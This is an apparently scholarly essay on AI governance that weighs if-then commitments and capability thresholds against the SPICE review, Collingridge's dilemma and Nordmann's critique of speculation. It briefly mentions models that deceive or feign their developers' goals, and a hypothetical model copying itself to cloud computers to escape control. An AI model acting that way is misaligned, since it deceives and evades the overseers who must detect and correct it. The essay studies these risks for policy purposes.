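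The SPICE review and AI capability thresholds have different triggers. SPICE faced review because the scientists wanted to take a new kind of step, even though everyone agreed that the physical risk was tiny. Other proposals for governing geoengineering relied on thresholds of size or risk. The scholars Edward Parson and David Keith, for example, proposed letting small experiments go ahead under existing rules, perhaps with modest extra requirements, and Owen notes that the SPICE balloon test would easily have qualified. Owen calls governance based mostly on direct risk "wholly insufficient", because it ignores the intentions that people objected to. Capability thresholds rest on a similar judgement about which risks are large enough to matter. They can trigger a review of a model that might help someone make a weapon, but would not by themselves prompt a discussion of whether to build a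 model that crosses no threshold and still changes how millions of people work.

One argument for the narrower trigger, a threshold tied to a specific danger, is that it leaves most harmless research alone. Almost any research can look like the start of a slippery slope, so a gate that stops whatever people find symbolically troubling may stop a great deal of harmless work.

The SPICE scientists also had less control over the rules than developers do, since they could discuss the criteria but not rewrite them. The person who led the drafting of the third version of Anthropic's policy explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it removed some requirements that seemed to be "distorting our safety efforts". People who work under a rule are often the first to notice that it works badly, but they are also the ones it inconveniences. Anthropic has given outsiders some role in judging its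 decisions. The company says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve its choice of external reviewers. But those reviewers advise the company whose model they are reviewing, whereas the SPICE panel advised a separate body that controlled the funding.

A developer can still decide to hold back its own model. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic paused willingly, whereas the SPICE scientists had no choice because the funder had not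 released the money.

A strong decision gate is harder to build for AI than it was for SPICE. SPICE was a small, publicly funded project with no rival about to launch its own balloon, so the team lost an experiment by waiting. An AI developer that waits may lose customers and influence to a less careful competitor. SPICE's funders could also easily enforce their decision, but no single body has an easy way to do this with companies that raise their own money. But a strong gate is more valuable for AI, because a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm, while the balloon test could do almost no direct harm.

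The purposes of general-purpose AI models are also harder to discuss than those of solar geoengineering. Owen points out that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet is a technology defined by its purpose, unlike nanotechnology, whose uses may be unclear at first. General-purpose AI models are closer to nanotechnology in this respect. A panel could not go through all the uses of such a model, as the SPICE panel tried to do for a balloon, but it could still ask why a company wants to build its next model and who would benefit.

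### Four questions for a frontier safety framework

The SPICE criteria are too specific to apply directly to AI, but the four dimensions behind them translate into questions that anyone could ask a developer.

- Which futures did you consider before choosing your thresholds, and what would you do about a harm that none of them covers? This is the question of anticipation. A list of dangerous abilities is only part of an answer, just as a register of the balloon's physical risks was only part of what the panel wanted.
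- What are you taking for granted, and what do you stand to gain? Reflexivity requires a developer to examine its reasons for building more capable models, as well as its tests. Changes to a policy can be evidence of such examination, but they can also be evidence of pressure.
- Who outside the industry helped to decide which harms matter, and did they have a say before you had settled the question? For inclusion, it is not enough to have technical experts check the results of tests that the company chose.
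- What have you delayed, changed or given up because of a test result or an objection from outside? Responsiveness shows in decisions. The best evidence is a case in which the developer would otherwise have gone ahead.

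## Do if-then commitments solve the problem of acting too early or too late?

Owen thought the SPICE review came too late, because the research councils had already decided to fund the project. But an earlier review would have had no balloon test to examine. This is a small version of the Collingridge dilemma. If-then commitments offer a way around it, because a developer decides early what it will do about a dangerous ability but acts only when tests suggest that a model has it or is close to having it. This works only if someone detects the danger in time and the developer then keeps its promise.

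### Collingridge's dilemma and his own remedy

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

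*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today anyone can measure the pollution, but cars are hard to change because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. So many other technologies have grown up around the car that changing it means changing them too.

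Collingridge believed that most attempts to escape the dilemma relied on better prediction, which he thought hopeless. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he treated error as unavoidable and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it.

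Collingridge recommended controllable technologies, which people can redirect in good time and at low cost. He also recommended choices that are flexible and insensitive to error. A flexible choice keeps other options open, as when planners build many small power plants instead of a few huge ones. A choice is insensitive to error if getting it wrong makes little difference to the final result. When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon them.

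Small plants have these qualities but give up economies of scale. Croy objects that people need some ability to predict before they can decide how much flexibility to pursue. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concludes that prediction is a matter of degree, and that developers should include some correctable options among those they pursue. This is a reasonable amendment to Collingridge's advice, which is most useful when people know roughly what might go wrong but not whether or when it will.

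Genus and Stirling find that scholars of responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, especially its politics. He thought competition, as well as entrenchment, could stop people from changing course. Rivals may become so sure of a technology's future that they compete only to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. Experts who work for large organisations tend to be too optimistic about the technologies those organisations favour. Projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure are also slow and expensive to correct. Frontier AI has at least the high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, so Collingridge would probably have expected trouble correcting it.

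Collingridge's answer was to share power among groups with different interests, each with a veto, and to keep debating a technology after its adoption. Genus and Stirling think he left important gaps. He did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups could influence stronger ones. His preference for small steps also fits badly with problems that need large, fast changes, such as climate change. They still take from him the idea that innovators should be accountable for how open and reversible their work is now, rather than for its predicted consequences.

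### The case for deciding early and acting late

Anthropic describes its original policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly. This is very close to Collingridge's problem. An if-then commitment separates the decision from the action. The developer decides what to do while it has little to lose, because no product yet depends on the dangerous ability, and acts later, when it has evidence from a real model. If the ability never appears, the developer has spent time and money only on testing and some preparation.

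By Collingridge's criteria, an if-then commitment is a good choice in several ways. Its fixed costs are low, and the developer remains free to improve its thresholds as it learns. The preparation may also be useful even if the developer prepared for the wrong danger. Karnofsky argues in the Carnegie Endowment primer that many threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for a model's weights. A company that protects its weights because it fears bioterrorism also protects them against dangers it hasn't thought of.

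Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that they could easily change, whereas an if-then commitment settles a decision in advance without making the technology easier to change. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, however clear its commitment was. The developer has to respond before the irreversible step, so an if-then commitment depends more on early warning than Collingridge's remedy does.

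If-then commitments are also hard to reconcile with Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can easily revise, because a promise is worth little if the person who made it can easily change it. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written after Anthropic dropped its original pause commitment, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. A defender of the policy replied that the plan had always depended on governments turning such promises into regulation.

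Both points seem right. Developers need to be able to correct a threshold that turns out to be badly drawn, but they should not be able to discard one because it is inconvenient. This is hard to ensure when the company itself judges whether a change is a correction.

### What a developer still has to know

To make a commitment, a developer must know enough to choose an ability and design a test for it. This is harder for some risks than for others. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), Edward Parson, who co-wrote the geoengineering proposal mentioned earlier, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that Collingridge's dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest.

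Parson finds that societies have done well when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. If a new industrial process releases a known pollutant, for example, regulators can measure the pollutant without fully understanding the process. Societies have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where knowledge was poor but control was strong. Those industries had a limited number of facilities or highly standardised designs, competent operators and wide agreement that accidents would be terrible, so engineers could build in several layers of protection.

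Societies have struggled more with newly discovered kinds of harm, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do to the ozone layer. Companies were already using CFCs on a large scale by the time scientists identified the problem. Risks that depend on how people respond to a technology and broad fields that cover many activities under one name are also difficult. Parson puts AI in this last group.

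His distinctions help show where if-then commitments are likely to work. Help with biological weapons is a new ability that would cause a fairly familiar kind of harm, so developers can describe it in advance and design tests. This is harder for a harm that builds up through millions of ordinary conversations. Karnofsky accepts in the Carnegie Endowment primer that if-then commitments don't suit risks that accumulate through many small incidents, and that people may handle those risks better by noticing problems and reacting to them. He also accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of.

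Even for biological weapons, the missing knowledge doesn't always arrive in time. By February 2026, Anthropic's models could pass most of its quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer show whether the risk was high or low. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Collingridge worried that knowledge would arrive after a technology had become hard to change, whereas here it arrived after the technology had already advanced.

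Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for doing so.

As models approach a threshold, people may also change their minds about what counts as dangerous. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed signs of deception or pretended to share their developers' goals. According to the post, models have now done, or nearly done, everything on its list, so companies should pause. People may have grown used to warning signs that would once have alarmed them, or the conditions may have been too crude to separate a dangerous model from an odd one. Since the post's author chose the conditions with hindsight, the exercise can't show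 which explanation is right, but either would be a problem for a developer writing thresholds today.

### An illustrative calculation

The value of an if-then commitment depends heavily on detecting the danger and keeping the promise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a dangerous ability emerges, and that it would cause 100 units of damage if nobody acted.

- Restricting development now costs 10, whether or not the danger comes, and prevents the damage.
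- Waiting costs nothing if the danger never comes and 100 if it does, or 20 on average.
- An if-then commitment costs 2 to prepare. If the danger comes, and the developer both detects it and keeps its promise, the safeguards and delay cost another 15. If the developer fails at either, the damage is 100.

Let *q* be the chance, if the danger comes, that the developer both detects it and keeps its promise. The expected cost of the commitment is then:

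2 + 0.2 × [15*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 22 − 17*q*

A perfectly reliable commitment costs 5, half as much as restricting development now. A useless one costs 22, slightly more than waiting, because the developer has paid for preparations that did no good. Even a fairly unreliable commitment beats waiting, as long as *q* is above about 0.12, but it beats restricting development now only when *q* is above about 0.71.

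That standard is demanding because *q* depends on the developer both detecting the danger and keeping its promise. If it has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, and then an 80% chance of keeping its promise, *q* is only 0.64. The expected cost is then 11.1, which is higher than the cost of restricting development now.

The choice also depends on how likely the danger is. The table gives the expected costs for three people who disagree about this but agree that *q* is 0.8.

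| Chance that the danger comes | Restrict now | Wait | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 18 |

These figures only partly support Karnofsky's hope that such people can agree on a commitment. The commitment is the best option for the sceptic and the person in the middle. The most worried person would rather restrict development now unless *q* were about 0.99, but still much prefers the commitment to waiting. The compromise therefore works best when restrictions are politically infeasible, and many supporters of if-then commitments saw the situation roughly that way.

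The calculation leaves out false alarms. If one in five harmless cases also led the developer to spend 15 on safeguards and delay, the expected cost would rise by 2.4, and a commitment would need a *q* of about 0.85 to beat restricting development now. But the example may make early restrictions look too attractive, because it assumes that someone already knows what to restrict, which Collingridge doubted, and that restricting it gives up few benefits. If restricting development cost 20 instead of 10, the commitment would beat it whenever *q* was above 0.12.

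### Why the promise may be harder to keep later

A developer makes its promise while the threshold is far away, but has to keep it when the company is larger and has more to lose, partly because of its customers. Anthropic has announced that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG is building Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into its core business and making it available to more than 276,000 employees. Companies that reorganise their work around AI models will expect those models to keep improving, and will have reason to complain about a long delay.

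Spending on computing can have a similar effect. Genus and Stirling summarise Collingridge's account of a "hedging circle" in electricity planning. Planners expected demand to grow and built power stations to meet it, consumers adjusted to the extra supply, and the forecast appeared to come true. AI developers could be in the same position. A company that contracts for large amounts of computing power because it expects high demand then needs to sell enough to pay for it. If it paused, it would have less to sell but would still have to pay for the computing.

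Entrenchment is still less of an obstacle to an if-then commitment than to changing the car, because the commitment usually requires a developer to hold back its next model, not to withdraw one that customers already use. Customers keep what they have and miss an improvement. This advantage disappears if testers discover the danger after release, or if a competitor offers the improvement instead.

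Competition therefore probably weakens the promise more than existing customers do. When Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The company also wrote that government policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, which suggests that entrenchment affects governments as well. Karnofsky had warned in the Carnegie Endowment primer that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also expected each ability to become cheaper to produce, which would bring in more competitors and make them less likely to all follow the same practices.

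These pressures can also affect detection. Anthropic's old policy required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, once a model reached a higher threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic said it changed the policy partly because these requirements created an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. When a test result is ambiguous, people who would suffer from a positive result may be more likely to believe it is negative. In the calculation, a developer's chances of detecting the danger and of keeping its promise could therefore fall together.

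If-then commitments may still succeed. Anthropic put its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place in May 2025, and it considers the burden on the company reasonable. But it warns that the burden may not stay reasonable as models become more capable.

### The collective-action problem

Competition creates a further difficulty because a developer that delays a model bears the full burden of the delay, while everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each has a reason not to cooperate alone. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes this argument about preparing for AI accidents in general, and expects developers to spend too little and rely on one another's efforts.

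Suppose that two developers each have a dangerous model, that safeguards cost each of them 15, and that one careless developer is enough to cause damage of 100, which each developer counts entirely as its own loss. If one expects the other to keep its promise, it should keep its own, because 15 is less than 100. If it expects the other to break its promise, it should break its own too, because the damage will happen anyway and safeguards would raise its loss from 100 to 115. Both would prefer to cooperate, but each needs assurance that the other will.

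The problem is worse if a developer bears only a tenth of the damage. Breaking the promise then costs the developer 10, less than the 15 it would pay for safeguards, so it gains by being careless whatever its rival does. Assurance is enough only when developers bear or care about most of the harm they could cause; otherwise, someone has to make carelessness more expensive.

Uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could contribute money to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold, as countries might do with climate change. When players were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it and understood the stakes. AI developers face a similar uncertainty about what level of ability is dangerous. The comparison is imperfect, because companies can negotiate and watch one another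 in ways that players in an experiment may not be able to.

Anthropic uses the collective-action argument to explain why it will not promise to pause alone, though it wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Its case is stronger for safeguards that a company could not provide alone. Its February announcement cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers. RAND judged this level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

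The argument is also convenient, because any developer can call itself the responsible one and say that stopping would only help its rivals. If all of them say so, none will stop. GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund accept that the problem is real, but they argue that if only collective action can keep the risk low, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They also point out that a pause by one company could have prompted collective action by credibly signaling that the company took the danger seriously.

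### What could make commitments more reliable

Legal force is the most direct remedy, because penalties deter developers from breaking their promises and a law can bind competitors too. Karnofsky's timetable in the September 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer began with a year or two of voluntary experiments. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might become possible after about two years. He thought the commitments would probably depend on qualified auditors as well as laws. Auditors help with detection because they have less reason than the developer to read an ambiguous result favourably.

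Developers can also make their promises depend on one another, as Anthropic has done in a limited way. This suits cases where each developer would cooperate if it trusted the others. Karnofsky suggests "escape clauses" that would release a developer if a competitor without similar safeguards was close to overtaking it. These clauses protect the more careful developer but make the arrangement fragile, because each developer that leaves gives the next a reason to follow.

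*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the same idea to governments. Powerful countries would agree to act if AI models showed specified dangerous abilities, and would have an interest in checking that other countries complied. A critic replied that this amounted to racing "to the brink" and hoping to stop there, and asked how the checking would work. The objection applies to any if-then commitment, but especially to a treaty, because countries would have to verify the danger and respond in whatever time remained. A wider safety margin would help but would cause more false alarms.

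Mengesha proposes a public registry of if-then plans. A public authority would publish or circulate a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud computing companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what triggers a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Organisations could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The authority could look for gaps and conflicts between plans before an emergency.

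The registry could raise *q* by letting developers see what others intend to do and by penalizing inaction. It could also reduce the damage when prevention fails, which matters because *q* will never reach 1. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because precise triggers limit their freedom and a badly chosen trigger harms either their credibility or safety. A bond would also have to be large to influence a company that expected to gain a lot by going ahead.

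Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the capacity to regulate before they know which rules they will need. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They argue that this would place almost no burden on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. This capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

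Giving a government its own testers and legal powers is perhaps the remedy closest to Collingridge's own, because it keeps options open at a low fixed cost. The testers could detect dangers that a developer had missed or chosen to ignore, and the government could use its legal powers to enforce a developer's promise. But it may still choose not to act, particularly if it sees AI as a source of growth or national power.

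Parson would go further and have regulators impose some controls before they fully understand a risk, provided they can adjust those controls later. Because the adjustments would have to be quick, he would give technical experts more authority, which he admits raises problems of accountability and democratic legitimacy. Genus and Stirling would probably see that as a serious drawback, since they think the most responsible way to govern innovation is "by democracy itself". Winter and Bullock's proposal is easier to reverse than early controls on research. If dangerous abilities never appear, a government can close its testing office, having lost little more than the office's budget.

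## Does setting a threshold require predicting the future?

A developer can promise to act when a model gains a dangerous ability without knowing when, or whether, that will happen. But it still has to decide which ability matters, how to recognise it and how early to start preparing. Scholars of emerging technologies have argued since the 2000s about how much of this anticipation is sensible. The best-known sceptic among them is Nordmann, who criticised "if and then" scenarios.

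### Why STS separates anticipation from prediction

Technology assessment, the practice of studying a technology's effects to advise policymakers, began in the 1960s as a form of prediction. Experts estimated the likely effects and weighed the drawbacks against the benefits. Urueña's *Responsibility through Anticipation* (2022) gives two reasons why scholars of anticipatory governance and responsible innovation reject this approach. A technology and the society that uses it change each other, so nobody can reliably forecast the outcome, especially for values or relationships. Forecasters also tend to assume that existing institutions won't change. A government that relies on their forecasts may treat one future as settled when people could still choose another.

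Urueña distinguishes four ways of using a picture of the future.

| Approach | What people do | Example | Do advocates of anticipatory governance and responsible innovation accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Work out what will probably happen, then prepare for it | Taking an umbrella because of the weather forecast | No |
| Strategic | Choose a future to reach or avoid, then work out the steps that lead to it | The oil company Shell's scenarios of the late 1960s and early 1970s | With caution in responsible innovation; less clearly in anticipatory governance |
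| Exploratory | Build several plausible futures and compare them | Scenarios for members of the public to discuss | Yes |
| Critical | Ask who produced a picture of the future, on what assumptions and in whose interest | Examining the claims of people who want technology to transform human nature | Yes |

A capability threshold is mostly strategic in this sense. Developers choose a future to avoid, such as a novice releasing a biological weapon, and work backwards to an ability that would make it possible. Urueña finds this approach hard to reconcile with anticipatory governance, because people who fix on one target may stop looking at alternatives. An exploratory exercise can succeed even if none of its futures happens, since people learn by comparing them. Developers could combine the two approaches by exploring many futures before choosing thresholds.

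### Nordmann's complaints about "if and then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) discusses human enhancement, which some philosophers expected nanotechnology to make possible. He noticed that ethicists often began with a mere possibility and ended with a demand. For example, he accepts that if biologists could stop people from ageing, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects to the claim that anyone who doubts that research will soon bring immortality is complicit in murder today. That claim assumes the treatment is possible, although nobody has produced any evidence that it is.

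One of Nordmann's three complaints about this habit is that it depends on credulity. He quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people spell words on a screen by concentrating. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that spelling through concentration was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

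He also complains that speculation wastes scarce ethical attention. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) gives the example of brain implants. Ethicists were discussing the privacy of people whose thoughts a machine could read, but few were discussing deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip add that ethicists who debate a technology's future dangers make its power seem more credible, which is why its most visionary promoters are the first to invite such debates.

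Nordmann's remaining complaint is that some of the questions make no sense. He argues that people cannot imagine being a fundamentally different kind of creature, so they cannot judge whether an "enhanced" humanity would be better off. They discuss one trait at a time instead, such as memory or strength, as though a person were a machine with adjustable settings.

Nordmann does accept some conditional warnings, such as the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if global warming continues at its current rate. People responded by asking whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of living underwater.

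### The replies to Nordmann

*Ethics Readiness of Technology* reports that even scholars who developed methods for studying possible futures accept part of the criticism. One of them, Brey (2021), writes that speculations about future technology have often been "way off the mark", which can leave ethicists exploring the wrong issues.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that the concern about speculation is a distraction. She thinks ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, whether or not it is current or likely. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can justify preparing for an improbable outcome if it is terrible enough. She also argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics.

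Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, replies that Roache wrongly treats thought experiments as speculative ethics. People who use a thought experiment know that its premise is imaginary, and he objects only when they start preparing for it as though it were going to happen. This doesn't refute Roache's point about severity, since people buy insurance against events they don't expect. But her argument needs some limit, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe bad enough to justify almost any preparation. Nordmann and Rip supply part of that limit by insisting that planners count what they give up elsewhere.

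Armin Grunwald, a scholar of technology assessment, takes a position between the two. He argues that ethical reflection on technology cannot exclude speculation entirely, because it always depends on uncertain knowledge about the future. But in his view ethicists must say how well supported their assumptions are, and he would call reflection on the speculative parts "explorative philosophy", not applied ethics. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* similarly argues that such work can identify research questions and prepare concepts before a technology is imminent.

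Urueña replies that Nordmann equates anticipation with prediction, and that advocates of anticipatory governance reject prediction too. Nordmann recommends examining current visions of the future and imagining alternative worlds, and Urueña counts both as forms of anticipation. The two therefore disagree less than they seem to. Urueña still learns from the criticism that people who ask "what if?" should examine the "if" as closely as its consequences.

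Grunwald's advice is probably the most useful for frontier safety frameworks. A developer could state how much evidence supports each of its threat models, so readers could tell a well-studied danger from a conjecture.

### Does the criticism apply to if-then commitments?

Nordmann's complaint about credulity is a weak objection to a well-designed if-then commitment, because the developer treats the "if" as only a possibility until a test gives it reason to act. Nordmann approved of a similar response to global warming.

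Nordmann and Rip also complained that nobody had much incentive to provide "reality checks" on promises about nanotechnology. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a partial reality check. It can show that a model gives good advice about pathogens, but not how many people would want to use that advice to kill.

Karnofsky's hardest tests raise a related difficulty because they shift the burden of proof to those who think a model is safe. Nordmann objected to a similar shift by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who in his view required sceptics about cognitive enhancement to justify refusing to prepare for it. But Karnofsky shifts the burden only after a real model has passed a demanding test.

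The complaint about wasted attention is harder to answer. Developers need testing teams and security staff long before a threshold is reached, and they train them to look for the listed dangers. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, find a similar problem in debates about quantum technology. They draw on Pierre-Benoît Joly, who observed that regulators tend to frame the risks of new technologies narrowly, around health, safety and the environment, and to leave out wider social questions. Joly also criticised anticipatory governance for paying too little attention to power and to the past and present. Thresholds for mass-casualty weapons fit this pattern. A company can still study other harms, but its promise to act covers only the listed ones.

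Nordmann and Rip's point about promoters also applies. A company that warns that its next model may be dangerous is also advertising how capable the model is. That is a reason to want outside evidence for the warning, though the warning may still be true.

Whether the complaint about meaningless questions applies depends on the threshold. In his later paper, Nordmann distinguishes events that could happen in the world as people know it from a future in which the world itself is different. Firefighters can train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power plant, and pilots can practise for engine failure in a thunderstorm, because versions of these events have happened before. Nordmann thinks such preparation requires no special knowledge of the future.

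Help with biological weapons is close to the firefighters' case. People have tried to make such weapons before, and the fear is that more of them would succeed. A threshold for automated AI research is closer to what Nordmann rejects, because it could mark the start of a period in which technology and institutions change very quickly, and it is hard to say beforehand what protection would be adequate then. Anthropic's version also includes an explicit forecast, since the company can cross the threshold just by expecting AI progress to double in speed.

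Nordmann would probably object to the purpose of if-then commitments. He thinks it is hubris to look for a moment to intervene that is neither too early nor too late, because nobody controls history well enough to find it. But a developer only has to decide when to hold back a model it owns, which doesn't require control over how society will develop.

Part of Nordmann's scepticism also looks less justified now. In 2007 he criticised Bostrom for asking people to consider that machines might match human intelligence within fifty years, which he said "remains incredible". In February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that one of its models could automate AI research. Nordmann may still have been right that Bostrom's argument was weak, since something isn't likely just because no one has proved it impossible. But deciding to ignore a future because it seems too remote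 also depends on a prediction.

### Planning for many futures at once

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments usually plan for disasters. Officials "predict then act", ranking dangers by likelihood and severity and preparing for those at the top. The UK's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks estimated to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues think predicting first works badly for AI, because experts disagree enormously about when particular abilities will arrive.

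The alternative, "monitor and adapt", comes from research on decisions under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on how likely different outcomes are. Planners look for measures that would work reasonably well in many futures, then watch for signs, chosen in advance, that they should change course. Dutch flood planning and US defence planning have used this approach.

Mengesha and colleagues write that if-then commitments "partially escape" the reliance on prediction. A commitment specifies who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when, and tests serve as "tripwires rather than forecasts". The escape is only partial because people can still disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it.

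Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments start with scenarios that differ as much as possible. In their scenarios for AI-enabled biological threats, the harm may be intended or unintended, the user may or may not be authorized to use the AI for that purpose, and access may be concentrated or widespread. Planners write a scenario for each of the eight combinations.

They then ask what a government would need to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers. Who would notice? Which agency would be responsible, and could it legally order the computers shut down? Officials can answer these questions without estimating how likely the event is.

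In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 possible government powers. It judged that all but one would generally need preparation, because officials could not improvise them in time. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy the team tried. But the researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each power, and they call the ranking tentative. The pilot shows that a small team can use the method, but it is weak evidence about which powers governments should invest in first.

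Choosing scenarios also involves prediction. If planners give every scenario equal weight, a danger that appears in many of them will dominate the results. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of emergency capabilities. A list of thresholds has the same weakness. A developer that writes four thresholds for deliberate misuse and one for accidents has in effect made a forecast, even if it never mentions a probability.

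Scenario planning and thresholds complement each other. Mengesha and colleagues' method shows what a government should be able to do, but it doesn't specify when to act. A threshold specifies when to act, but only for dangers that the people who set it thought of.

### The forecasts that remain

An if-then commitment replaces the question of when a danger will arrive with four narrower ones:

- Which ability would make severe harm possible?
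- Which test would reveal that ability?
- How fast will the ability grow?
- How long will the safeguards take to build?

If a developer gets either of the first two wrong, the commitment may never take effect. The other two determine how wide the safety margin must be.

Suppose testers can measure an ability with a score that doubles every *d* months, and they run the test every *t* months. When a test shows that the score has reached a trigger level, the developer starts building safeguards, which take *s* months to finish.

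In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger. The developer discovers that the ability has passed the trigger *t* months later, and the safeguards are ready *s* months after that. In the meantime, the ability has been growing for *t* + *s* months. For the safeguards to be ready by the time it reaches the threshold, the trigger must sit at this fraction of the threshold:

2^(−(*t* + *s*)/*d*)

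If a developer tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards, the ability can grow for nine months before the safeguards are ready. The trigger must therefore be set at about 0.35 of the threshold if the ability doubles every six months, or 0.125 if it doubles every three. The table also shows what happens if the developer tests more often or builds the safeguards in advance.

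| Ability doubles every | Tests every 3 months, safeguards take 6 | Tests every month, safeguards take 6 | Tests every 3 months, safeguards already built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 6 months | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 3 months | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A wrong forecast can leave a developer without safeguards when it needs them. If the developer expects an ability to double every six months, it might set the trigger at 0.35 times the threshold. But if the ability actually doubles every three months, it will reach the threshold four and a half months after passing the trigger, while the safeguards may take nine months to arrive. By then the ability will be about 2.8 times the threshold. If the developer instead sets the trigger for a doubling time of three months and the ability takes six, the safeguards will be ready at least nine months early, and the developer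 will have paid for protection that it didn't yet need.

The developer can depend less on the forecast by preparing earlier. Once the safeguards exist, the trigger for switching them on moves only from 0.71 to 0.50 when the doubling time falls from six months to three. A firm commitment to pause has much the same effect, because if the developer stops development as soon as a test shows that a model has passed the trigger, the margin has to cover only the time between tests. Anthropic has made its promise to delay more conditional, so it now relies more on its forecasts.

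The calculation leaves out several complications. Many abilities have no natural scale on which "half the threshold" means anything, and a test score stops rising once a model answers nearly everything correctly. Testers may also underestimate a model. If better prompts or tools would double its measured ability, the trigger must be halved, to about 0.18 or 0.06 in the two main examples.

Growth may not be steady either. Mengesha and colleagues note that abilities can emerge abruptly, and no margin helps if a model jumps from well below the trigger to well above the threshold between tests. Automated AI research is a particular problem because models that speed up research could shorten the doubling time while the developer is relying on it.

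Setting a safety margin involves the kind of prediction that STS scholars distrust, and the workshop on brain–computer interfaces shows why. But the prediction in the workshop's minutes concerned a device about fourteen years away that would have to work in a different way. For a safety margin, the developer extends a measured trend by nine months and can correct the estimate after every test. That is a much smaller claim about the future, and people outside the company could check it if the company published its results.

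### How good has foresight been?

An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was COVID-19. British planners had expected a pandemic but had not allowed for one that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues write that this omission made the response ineffective.

Experts have also missed developments that were already under way. Nordmann gives the example of fracking, a way of extracting oil and gas by fracturing rock. The idea was not new, but technology assessors overlooked it because they were looking too far ahead, expecting the latest scientific advances to determine how people would get their energy.

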